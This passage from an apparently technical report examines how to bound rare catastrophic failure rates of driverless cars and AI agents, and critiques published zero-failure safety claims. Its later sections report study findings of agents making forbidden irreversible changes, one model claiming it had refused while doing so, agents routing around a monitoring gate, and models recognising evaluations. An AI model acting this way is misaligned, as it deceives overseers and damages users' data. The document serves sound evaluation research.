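A single death changes the result drastically. With 90% prior confidence, the method then requires about 1.56 billion miles to support the same claim, compared with 435 million by the ordinary Poisson bound. After a death, the least favourable prior assigns the good car the lowest death rate allowed, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in $10^{15}$ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so one death counts heavily against the assessor's belief that the car is good.

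Suppose the developer's goal in the running example is one catastrophe in 100,000 runs. The 2,000 clean runs would then meet the 0.1% threshold if the certifier had been at least 72% confident beforehand that the system met the goal. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, and on how often similar verified systems turned out to be safe. A general AI system has no similar systems with long service records, and no emergency stop covers everything it might do, so a certifier would have little basis for choosing 72% over 30%.

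### When the car changes

All these calculations add up miles as though one unchanging car had driven them, but companies keep updating the software and moving into new cities. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version that replaces one with 69 million clean miles, enough for the claim at 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

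More clean miles for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. Under the least favourable prior, the new version is worse only if the old one was nearly perfect, and a very long clean record makes near-perfection more plausible. This is counterintuitive but correct, because a new version is more likely to fall short of an excellent predecessor.

Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted a separate monthly trend for each company.

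| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Variance relative to Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.0 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.1 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 3.0 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.1 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Pooling all four companies gives about 0.11 disengagements per 1,000 miles, less than a fifth of Zoox's rate. Pooling over time is also misleading. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, or 58% a year, so a two-year average overstates the rate for the cars on the road at the end of that period.

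Waymo's monthly counts varied twice as much as a Poisson process predicts. The decline in its rate would be significant in a one-sided 5% test using the Poisson standard error, but it isn't after Pan and colleagues correct for the extra variation. Their model uses calendar months rather than software versions, so it can't show which update changed a rate, or whether a change of routes did.

A falling disengagement rate does not show that a car is getting safer. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers may become less attentive as the car improves, and that judging companies by disengagements rewards them for reducing disengagements rather than danger. Even a real downward trend does not show that the latest update is safe, because that update may have made the car worse.

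AI developers can change a model, its prompt or its tools in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues want them to document every change and retest whatever it affects. If the developer in the running example replaced the model after 1,500 runs, and the certifier had no grounds for counting the earlier results, only 500 clean runs would count, and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.6%.

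### Miles and tasks

Driving is one job, and a company can limit it to particular streets and weather, so miles driven in one part of that territory are reasonable evidence about miles in another. An AI system's performance on tax returns is poor evidence about how it will handle network repairs, which is why the running example's catastrophe bound is so much higher for untested task families. A certifier could add up runs, as is done with miles for driverless cars, if the system did only tax returns, but a total across unrelated kinds of work isn't comparable evidence.

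Road safety also has a human benchmark, because governments count both deaths and miles. By contrast, hardly anyone records how many client files accountants destroy per thousand tax returns. Pan and colleagues note that AI incident reports describe what went wrong but not how many tasks or hours the systems completed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

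## Estimating failure rates too low to test directly

To show that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one run in 10,000, an evaluator needs 29,956 runs without a catastrophe, drawn at random from the system's ordinary use. Researchers have proposed several methods that need far fewer runs, though each relies on an assumption in place of most of them: testing only in dangerous situations, extrapolating from near misses, breaking a catastrophe into steps, and proving that part of the system's behaviour is safe.

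### Testing the dangerous part of use

Suppose a system can cause a catastrophe only when it has permission to permanently delete data, and 1% of its tasks give it that permission. If the certifier tests only those tasks and sees no catastrophe in 299 runs, the catastrophe rate among them is below 1% at 95% confidence. Because they are 1% of all tasks, the overall rate is below 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Establishing the same bound by sampling from all tasks would take about 100 times as many runs.

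The calculation fails if the other 99% of tasks aren't safe. If the system also sends confidential files to strangers on one in 1,000 of those tasks, its overall catastrophe rate is at least about ten times the certified limit, and the test could not have revealed it.

Testing both parts makes the assumption unnecessary but eliminates the saving. If all the risk lies in the dangerous tasks, the certifier needs 299 clean runs on them. If it all lies in the remaining tasks, the certifier needs about 29,657 clean runs on those. Since either could be true, the certifier needs both sets of runs, which again total 29,956. Dividing the tasks into groups (stratified sampling) therefore saves no runs in a test without failures unless the certifier already knows something about the groups. Even partial knowledge helps. For example, if other evidence already showed that the rate in the remaining tasks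 was below one in 20,000, about 600 clean runs on the dangerous tasks would be enough.

The 1% share also has to be right. If users give the system permission to delete data in 3% of tasks, the same 299 runs support a limit no lower than three in 10,000.

Importance sampling is more flexible. Evaluators run dangerous tasks more often than they occur in use, then give each failure the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the task in use}}{\text{probability of the task in the test}}.$$

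Suppose half the test runs come from ordinary use and half from the dangerous 1% of tasks. A dangerous task is then 50.5 times as likely in the test as in use, so a catastrophe on one gets a weight of 1/50.5. Every other task is half as likely in the test as in use, so a catastrophe there gets a weight of 2. If 3,000 runs produce ten catastrophes, all on dangerous tasks, the estimated overall rate is about one in 15,000. One more catastrophe, on a task outside the dangerous 1%, would multiply that estimate by about 11.

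DNV, a company that assesses industrial safety, describes such a procedure for autonomous ships, drones and robots in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026). A statistical model first estimates, from successive simulated runs, where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. The evaluators then draw a share $\alpha$ of their test runs from the suspect region and the rest from ordinary conditions. The runs from ordinary conditions ensure that no failure can have a weight above $1/(1-\alpha)$, even if the model has misjudged the boundary.

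Weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the exact bound doesn't apply. With $N$ runs and a permitted error of $\beta$, Dietrich and colleagues use

$$U = \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average weighted failure per run and $\hat V$ is its variance. Good targeting makes the variance small, which tightens the bound.

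One test of the method used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.38% at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. That is a real improvement, but a failure that happens more than once in 100 flights isn't rare. The other example, a car's cruise control, failed 0.8% of the time.

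The formula would work poorly for much lower rates. If the test finds no failures, the first two terms are zero and the third is at least $8.6/N$ at 95% confidence, nearly three times the $3/N$ of the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take at least 86,000 runs, more than plain testing needs. The bound is larger because it has to allow for failures in places the search didn't cover.

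Evaluators also have to know how probable each test task is in ordinary use. Simulator designers choose those probabilities themselves, but nobody can specify how likely a user is to make a particular request of a general AI system. A certifier could at best sort tasks into broad categories and estimate the share of each from usage records. DNV states that the guarantee depends on the simulator and on the assumed operating conditions.

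### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail score treats all clean runs alike, however close they came to failure. To distinguish between such runs, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the elicitation probability of each query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. This is the chance that a language model's answer to the query shows a given harmful behaviour. For example, a query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

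They then used extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values come from. Jones and colleagues assume one type, the Gumbel, for the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. The share of queries above a high score then falls exponentially as the score rises. If one query in $n$ has a score above $\psi_n$, then

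$$\psi_n = \frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest test scores and extends the line to larger $n$. In terms of the original probability, every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold drop in frequency, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. A test that ran 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

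Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more, and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Converting their average errors from logarithms gives these typical factors:

| Quantity forecast | Error, extreme-value method | Error, bell curve |
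|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. That accuracy is impressive for events that hadn't occurred in the test, and such forecasts could give a developer reason to look harder. They can't serve as an upper bound on the catastrophe rate, because forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave calculating the uncertainty to later work.

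The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, because that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But ten points from a small test can't show whether the line stays straight at that scale. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model.

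The elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which software can calculate directly from the model. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers, 100 to 500 per query, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. A catastrophe caused by an agent may follow hours of varied actions, so its probability on a task can't be calculated directly. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating the task would take tens of thousands of runs of that task alone.

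### Looking inside small models

Earlier work tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from a model's internal calculations. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used language models with one, two or four layers, small enough that they could estimate the true probabilities directly by brute force. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs and picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the measured rates for the rarest outputs are rough. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

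One group of methods searched for inputs that triggered the output and reweighted them, as in importance sampling. Another method recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its output. It split each set into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. Searching worked better overall. But when the search finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero, and Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero. They adjusted the estimates using the known true rates, which a certifier wouldn't have.

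Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced that measure with one that can handle zeros. They also adapted multilevel splitting, which keeps the activations that come closest to producing the rare output, generates variations on them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion. The method doesn't require the two halves of an activation to be independent, but it generates its variations from a fitted model of typical activations, so any error in that model carries over to the estimate.

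When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would rather overestimate a failure rate than underestimate it, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't provide a 95% confidence bound. In all these experiments, the rare event was a single token (a word or part of one), and the researchers had specified the input distribution exactly.

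### Bounding a catastrophe step by step

Some catastrophes need several things to go wrong in order. For example, an agent orders the deletion of a client's records, a checkpoint lets the order through, and the backup fails. The overall probability is

$$q = p_1\,p_2\,p_3,$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Three modest bounds of one in ten would therefore give an overall bound of one in 1,000.

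The simplest way to combine them is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the three steps. Each step then needs 39 clean runs, for a total of 117, whereas testing the whole sequence would take 2,995. A joint calculation reduces the total to 30, or ten per step. If the true product of the step rates were one in 1,000, failures would be hardest to detect when every step had a rate of 10%. Even then, the probability of 30 clean runs would be $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, which is within the permitted 5%.

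Those 30 runs can replace thousands only if the step tests measure the right conditional probabilities, meaning how often each step fails once the earlier ones have failed. Suppose one hidden fault, such as a stolen administrator account, disables all three protections in 10% of cases. Each step then fails 10% of the time in separate tests, and multiplying those rates gives 0.1%, but the whole sequence actually fails 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often. To catch this, the certifier would have to test the backup in situations that follow the first two failures, which are rare and hard to recreate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that testing the parts separately has no advantage over testing the whole unless there is some limit on how the failures depend on each other.

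Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones and give the agent a few attempts at each from a prepared starting state. In a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata's team asked how many attempts an agent with that record could make once deployed before its chance of completing the task at least once might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

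The answer depends on what a failure erases. The worst case that fits the record is a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of managing this within $B$ attempts is at most

$$(B-3)\times 0.0881^4.$$

Under a full reset, this risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit drops to ten attempts. While the risk is low, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it under a full reset but can multiply it by nearly 16 when the agent keeps its progress.

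The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of success never exceeds its rate in the test, whatever it has done before. An agent that learns from its failures would break the second condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between prepared states and real ones the transport assumption and acknowledge that the test doesn't check it. They also cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates could understate how often agents completed the whole task.

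### Proving part of the behaviour safe

In the deletion example, the certifier simply assumed that 99% of use was safe. Ray and Thakkar try to prove such claims for ordinary software. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions and asks a logic solver to show that the program behaves correctly throughout a region. It runs tests only where the solver can't decide. If the proofs cover everything except a share $w$ of use, and the permitted failure rate is $q_0$, the number of clean runs falls to

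$$n \approx \frac{3w}{q_0}.$$

For a limit of one failure in a billion, plain testing takes three billion runs. If the solver can't decide one input in 1,000, three million runs on the undecided inputs are enough. If the undecided share is below one in a billion, no runs are necessary. These figures are calculated rather than experimental, and they assume a single undecided region. For several regions, DiSE needs a Bonferroni correction, which would raise the multiplier of 3 in these run counts to about 7.6 for 100 regions. Allowing testing to stop at any time raises it slightly more.

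Ray and Thakkar tested the tool on 126 small programs from a software-verification competition. The tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, but plain sampling gave a narrower interval on 62. The original collection had 601 programs, and most of those they excluded used unsupported operations or ran past the time limit. Partial proof helps most when a program has a large region that is easy to prove safe and a small one that isn't.

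No current solver could do this for all the behaviour of a large language model, but one might do it for the software around the model, such as a checkpoint that asks a person to confirm deletions. If a developer proved that no deletion gets past the checkpoint unapproved, the certifier could leave unapproved deletions out of the test and concentrate on the catastrophes that the proof doesn't cover. The certifier would still need a value for the share $w$. Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly. If undecided inputs are three times as common in use as that distribution implies, the bound is a third of what it should be.

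### What RoMA and gRoMA assume

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate, and the developer then shows that the system meets it. Separating the stages is sensible because the acceptable rate is a political choice. For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the system's internals.

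RoMA starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies slightly altered by glare or noise. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

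Levy and Perl's method, RoMA, extrapolates from a bell curve instead of making millions of runs. In their example, an automatic braking system, the permitted failure rate is one in a billion, which corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above it, so testing those scores for normality provides almost no evidence about the part of the curve where failures occur. Suppose one altered image in a million triggers a separate fault. A sample of 1,000 would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, the scores could look normal, and RoMA could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is at least one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

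Small errors in the fit also matter. If the estimated standard deviation is 10% too low and the calculated rate is one in a billion, the true rate is about 34 times higher.

The normality assumption often fails for language models. When researchers changed single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently failed the normality test even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close. In one case, it estimated that the model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. But agreement at a failure rate of about 5% is no evidence that the estimates are accurate at one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest that a developer could choose a different kind of alteration for which the scores do look normal, such as replacing words with similar ones. The certificate would then cover those alterations but not the typing errors that users make.

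gRoMA also alters only inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so mistakes on unaltered inputs don't count. And the braking example compares a probability per altered image with a limit per hour of driving. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

Levy and Perl report no test results for the braking system and don't say how many images it would need, although they note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the number in advance. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires

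$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

images. Plain testing without a failure would need about 4.6 billion.

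## Published zero-failure results and whether they hold in use

AI developers often publish safety tests in which their model did nothing harmful. Most of these tests are far too small to show that a model meets a catastrophe threshold of one in 1,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so by the rule of three, a result with no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the model's harm rate. This bound applies only to the test's prompts and conditions, which may differ from those in actual use.

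### How much 520 clean prompts show

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how strongly a result with no failures favours one harm rate over another. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The examples compare a given rate with half that rate because a 50% improvement is the most common claim in safety reports.

A model with a 1% harm rate has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. For a model with a 0.5% harm rate, the chance is 7.4%, about 14 times as high. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, a ratio of only 1.3. An observer who considered these two rates equally likely before the test would be only 56% confident in the lower one after seeing no harmful answers.

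In general, if the higher rate is $p$ and the lower one is $rp$, the likelihood ratio of $n$ clean prompts is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

The observer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda$, so a value near 1 means that the test made almost no difference.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Shift in the odds after 520 clean prompts | Prompts for a 10-fold shift | Prompts for a 100-fold shift |
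|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14-fold | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 1.003-fold | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a shift to demand depends on the cost of a mistake. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay needs a 100-fold shift. If the test has to bring $\Lambda$ down to $\tau$ and the evaluators can afford at most $N$ prompts, solving for $p$ gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean test is informative enough:

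$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts, the boundary for a mere doubling of the odds is a harm rate of about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

A confidence bound excludes high failure rates without naming an alternative, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on which two rates are compared. After 2,995 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is below 0.1%. Compared with a failure rate of 0.1%, that result is only 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.05%, but 20 times as likely if the system never fails. Certification only requires showing that the rate is below the threshold, so the bound is enough. The ratio is more useful when a developer claims to have halved a known harm rate.

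Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, using a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts as an example. The example is misleading because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests a lower rate. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur gives the rate at which the direction changes but doesn't account for it in the headline comparison.

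### Eight test suites against the boundary

Kaur then checked the size of eight safety suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. Meeting the same limit for a 0.1% harm rate takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would complete the largest suite without a harmful answer 12% of the time.

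Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. They would detect it 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with the largest suite.

The audit measures the suites' sizes, not the results obtained with them. Kaur's calculations assume the harm rates and treat the prompts as independent. Many prompts come from shared templates, so the true position is worse than calculated. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur justifies putting them on one scale by noting that developers cite all of them to support releasing a model.

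Besides running more prompts, evaluators can get evidence by having a skilled team try to elicit harmful behaviour. Suppose the team succeeds with 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds shift nine-fold towards "acceptable", about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would shift them in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team instead succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would shift the odds less than eight-fold. These rates are illustrative. To measure the success rate on dangerous models, evaluators would need to try the procedure on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. Each campaign also counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

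### Missing denominators

Readers can compute a bound from a published zero-failure result only if they know the number of trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for such results from eight developers in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. For each developer, Singh took the earliest qualifying document, giving priority to those that reported a count and a zero or near-zero result. The upper bounds in the table follow from the counts if the listed units are independent.

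| Developer and model | Reported result | Unit | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Tasks, with 30 attempts at each | 52.7% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 20.6% |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% "defect rate" for self-harm | Not stated | None |
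| Amazon, Nova Premier | Within the safety threshold | Not stated | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Below professional capability | Not stated | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | Not stated | None |

The eighth developer, Mistral, had no qualifying document among the 50 news posts Singh searched. Microsoft's figure might not be an exact zero, because four failures in 1,000 would also round to 0%.

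The three numerical bounds are not comparable. OpenAI's covers further attempts at the same task, not other tasks. Anthropic's covers the share of similar tasks that the model would solve at least once in 30 attempts. Counting 30 attempts at each of four tasks as 120 trials would give a much lower bound of 2.5%, but that bound would apply only to the average success rate on those four tasks. Solving a task at least once in 30 attempts is also easier than solving it on a single attempt. A model that succeeds on 2.3% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of solving the task at least once in 30.

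The audit can't show how common these omissions are. It included only documents from the first eight months of 2025, so it doesn't describe current practice. A developer who left the denominator out of one claim may also have given it elsewhere.

A published result can also count prompts when the share of harmful answers matters more to users. Kaur describes Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, which gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't publish the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce harm to within a few percentage points, but not the share of answers that are harmful.

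*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under a stricter rule on network access and found none that the rule would cause to fail. For a group of solutions to 25 tasks, it gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the share of solutions affected, assuming the solutions are independent. If only the tasks are independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%. Another 13 solutions could not be evaluated. Counting those as failures raises the first limit to 27.17%, so the missing results affect the limit more than the choice between counting solutions and counting tasks.

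### Eight clean runs of the same task

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied how reliably a harmful action recurs. Nine AI models worked on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each model attempted 14 of the tasks eight times each and the other six at least 16 times each. After every run, a program compared the final database with the original to detect irreversible changes outside the task's scope.

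No model caused damage every time it ran a given task. During development of the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and in these a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% for three other models tested to check the result, but it came from only five such combinations, and Khurdi had set a minimum of eight before the test.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, caused damage on only one task, which required a committee's approval before an irreversible change. It did so in five of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would show no damage 26% of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

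Eight clean runs therefore prove little. The exact two-sided 95% interval for a task with no damage in eight runs extends to

$$1-0.025^{1/8} = 36.9\%.$$

The one-sided bound that a certificate would use is 31.2%. Both apply only to repeated runs of that task.

Khurdi concludes that audits before release cannot certify agents that take actions, and that checks should happen at each irreversible action. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because if damage occurs at random on a given task, auditors can detect it and measure its rate with enough independent runs. The data show that one run per task is too few to rule out damage on that task. Khurdi also designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly common but not certain, so the study doesn't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

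The study also shows that an evaluation can miss failures, which is more worrying for anyone relying on a published zero. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. An evaluator who read only its messages would have recorded all 12 as safe refusals. The other models rarely did this, but the benchmark's original checker also missed failures. In the confirmatory set, it marked 18 of the 20 damaging runs of this task as successes because it checked only the database fields named in the goal.

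### When the conditions change

A correct bound on the test's failure rate doesn't limit the failure rate in use unless something links the two. Kaur argues this with the example of a system that fails only on a certain kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of its actual use. The system will probably have no failures in the test, but it will fail nearly every time in use.

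Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real requests. A gap is unsurprising because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

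Starting conditions can change the failure rate even when the task is the same. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhao from the driverless-car study) had one AI agent continue work that another had begun. The second agent broke the safety rules in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean workspace, but in 11.5% when it inherited the first agent's files, as it did in the relay. The clean-workspace test overstated the rate here, but such a test could understate it in other cases.

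An evaluator can also go wrong by using records made under one set of permissions to predict harm under another. With no restrictions, an agent in the same study caused harm in 34.5% of episodes. Zhao and colleagues considered a gate that blocks commands a monitor scores as risky. If every blocked command had ended the episode, the rate would have fallen to 24.5%, just under their 25% ceiling. But the gate let the agent try something else after a block, and in live runs it caused harm in 28.8% of episodes. The original records contained no refusals, so they gave no evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

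Earlier results are even weaker evidence about use once the model is replaced. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 episodes, and it reproduced none of them exactly, whereas the old model reproduced them all. The old records therefore could not establish the new model's harm rate, which may have been higher or lower. Updates to driverless cars raise the same problem.

### Systems that recognise a test

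A change in conditions is hardest to rule out when the system detects it. Singh cites a 2025 paper reporting that language models often detect when they are being evaluated, and a 2026 paper reporting that detecting this has a limited effect on their behaviour. In the AGENT-RISK experiments, telling an agent about the gate made it abandon more tasks than the records of uninformed agents predicted. This shows that telling a system about oversight can change the rate an evaluator is trying to measure, though it isn't evidence of deception.

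Suppose the system recognises a share $s$ of the test runs, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. If recognition is unrelated to how dangerous the task is, the failure rate in the test is $(1-s)$ times the rate in use. At $s = 90\%$, the evaluators need about 29,950 clean runs for the same certificate, instead of 2,995. If the system recognises every test run, no number of clean runs is enough.

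Nobody knows $s$ for a given system. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or compare test results with records of ordinary use, but a result with no failures can't itself show whether the system behaved better because it was being tested. A high success rate against a known dangerous model doesn't remove this uncertainty because, as Kaur notes, the new model may be better at recognising the test.

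### An allowance for transfer

A certifier could deal with these differences by adding an allowance to the bound. Suppose there is good reason to believe that the catastrophe rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by at most $\delta$. The certificate then requires

$$U + \delta < q_0.$$

With the running example's threshold of 0.1%, the allowance uses up the permitted rate quickly.

| Allowance $\delta$ | Clean runs needed | Systems that more testing can help to certify |
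|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | Test rate below 0.1% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 5,990 | Test rate below 0.05% |
| 0.09 points | 29,956 | Test rate below 0.01% |
| 0.1 points | No number is enough | None |

The last row follows because $U$ is above zero after any finite test. A better statistical method can't avoid the problem. Two systems could both fail in 0.05% of test runs, while the first fails in 0.05% of uses and the second in 0.1%, a difference that the allowance of 0.05 percentage points permits. Their test results would have the same distribution, so any rule would pass both equally often. A valid rule passes the second system, which is unfit, at most 5% of the time, so it also passes the first at most 5% of the time.

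Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for tests that restart an agent from a saved state. Let $m$ be the share of episodes that need rerunning, $\gamma$ the largest error that restarting can introduce in each, and $\zeta$ the gap between the true harm rate and the permitted ceiling. If $m\gamma \ge \zeta$, no valid test can certify a safe change more often than it is allowed to certify an unsafe one. The gap is smaller than the ceiling unless the true harm rate is zero, so $m\gamma$ can be too large even when it is much smaller than the ceiling.

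If one real task in 1,000 is of a kind that the test never includes, failing on all of them would use up an allowance of 0.1 percentage points. In four comparisons between restarted and live agents, Zhao and colleagues found that harm rates were 0.1 to 0.8 points higher in the live agents. They considered this close agreement, and it was for harm rates between 3% and 29%. The error might well be smaller for rarer events, but showing that would probably take about as many live runs as a direct test.

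The capability half of the rule has room for a much larger allowance. The example system's lower bound for new templates in the listed families is 82.9%, so it would still clear the 81% threshold after subtracting 1.8 points.

A relative allowance is sometimes easier to defend. The overall failure rate in use is at most three times the test's if every kind of task in use also appears in the test, none is more than three times as common in use as in the test, and the system fails equally often on each kind in both settings. In that case, about 9,000 clean runs would be enough. But this bound doesn't cover tasks that the test leaves out.

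### Proofs that no algorithm can decide

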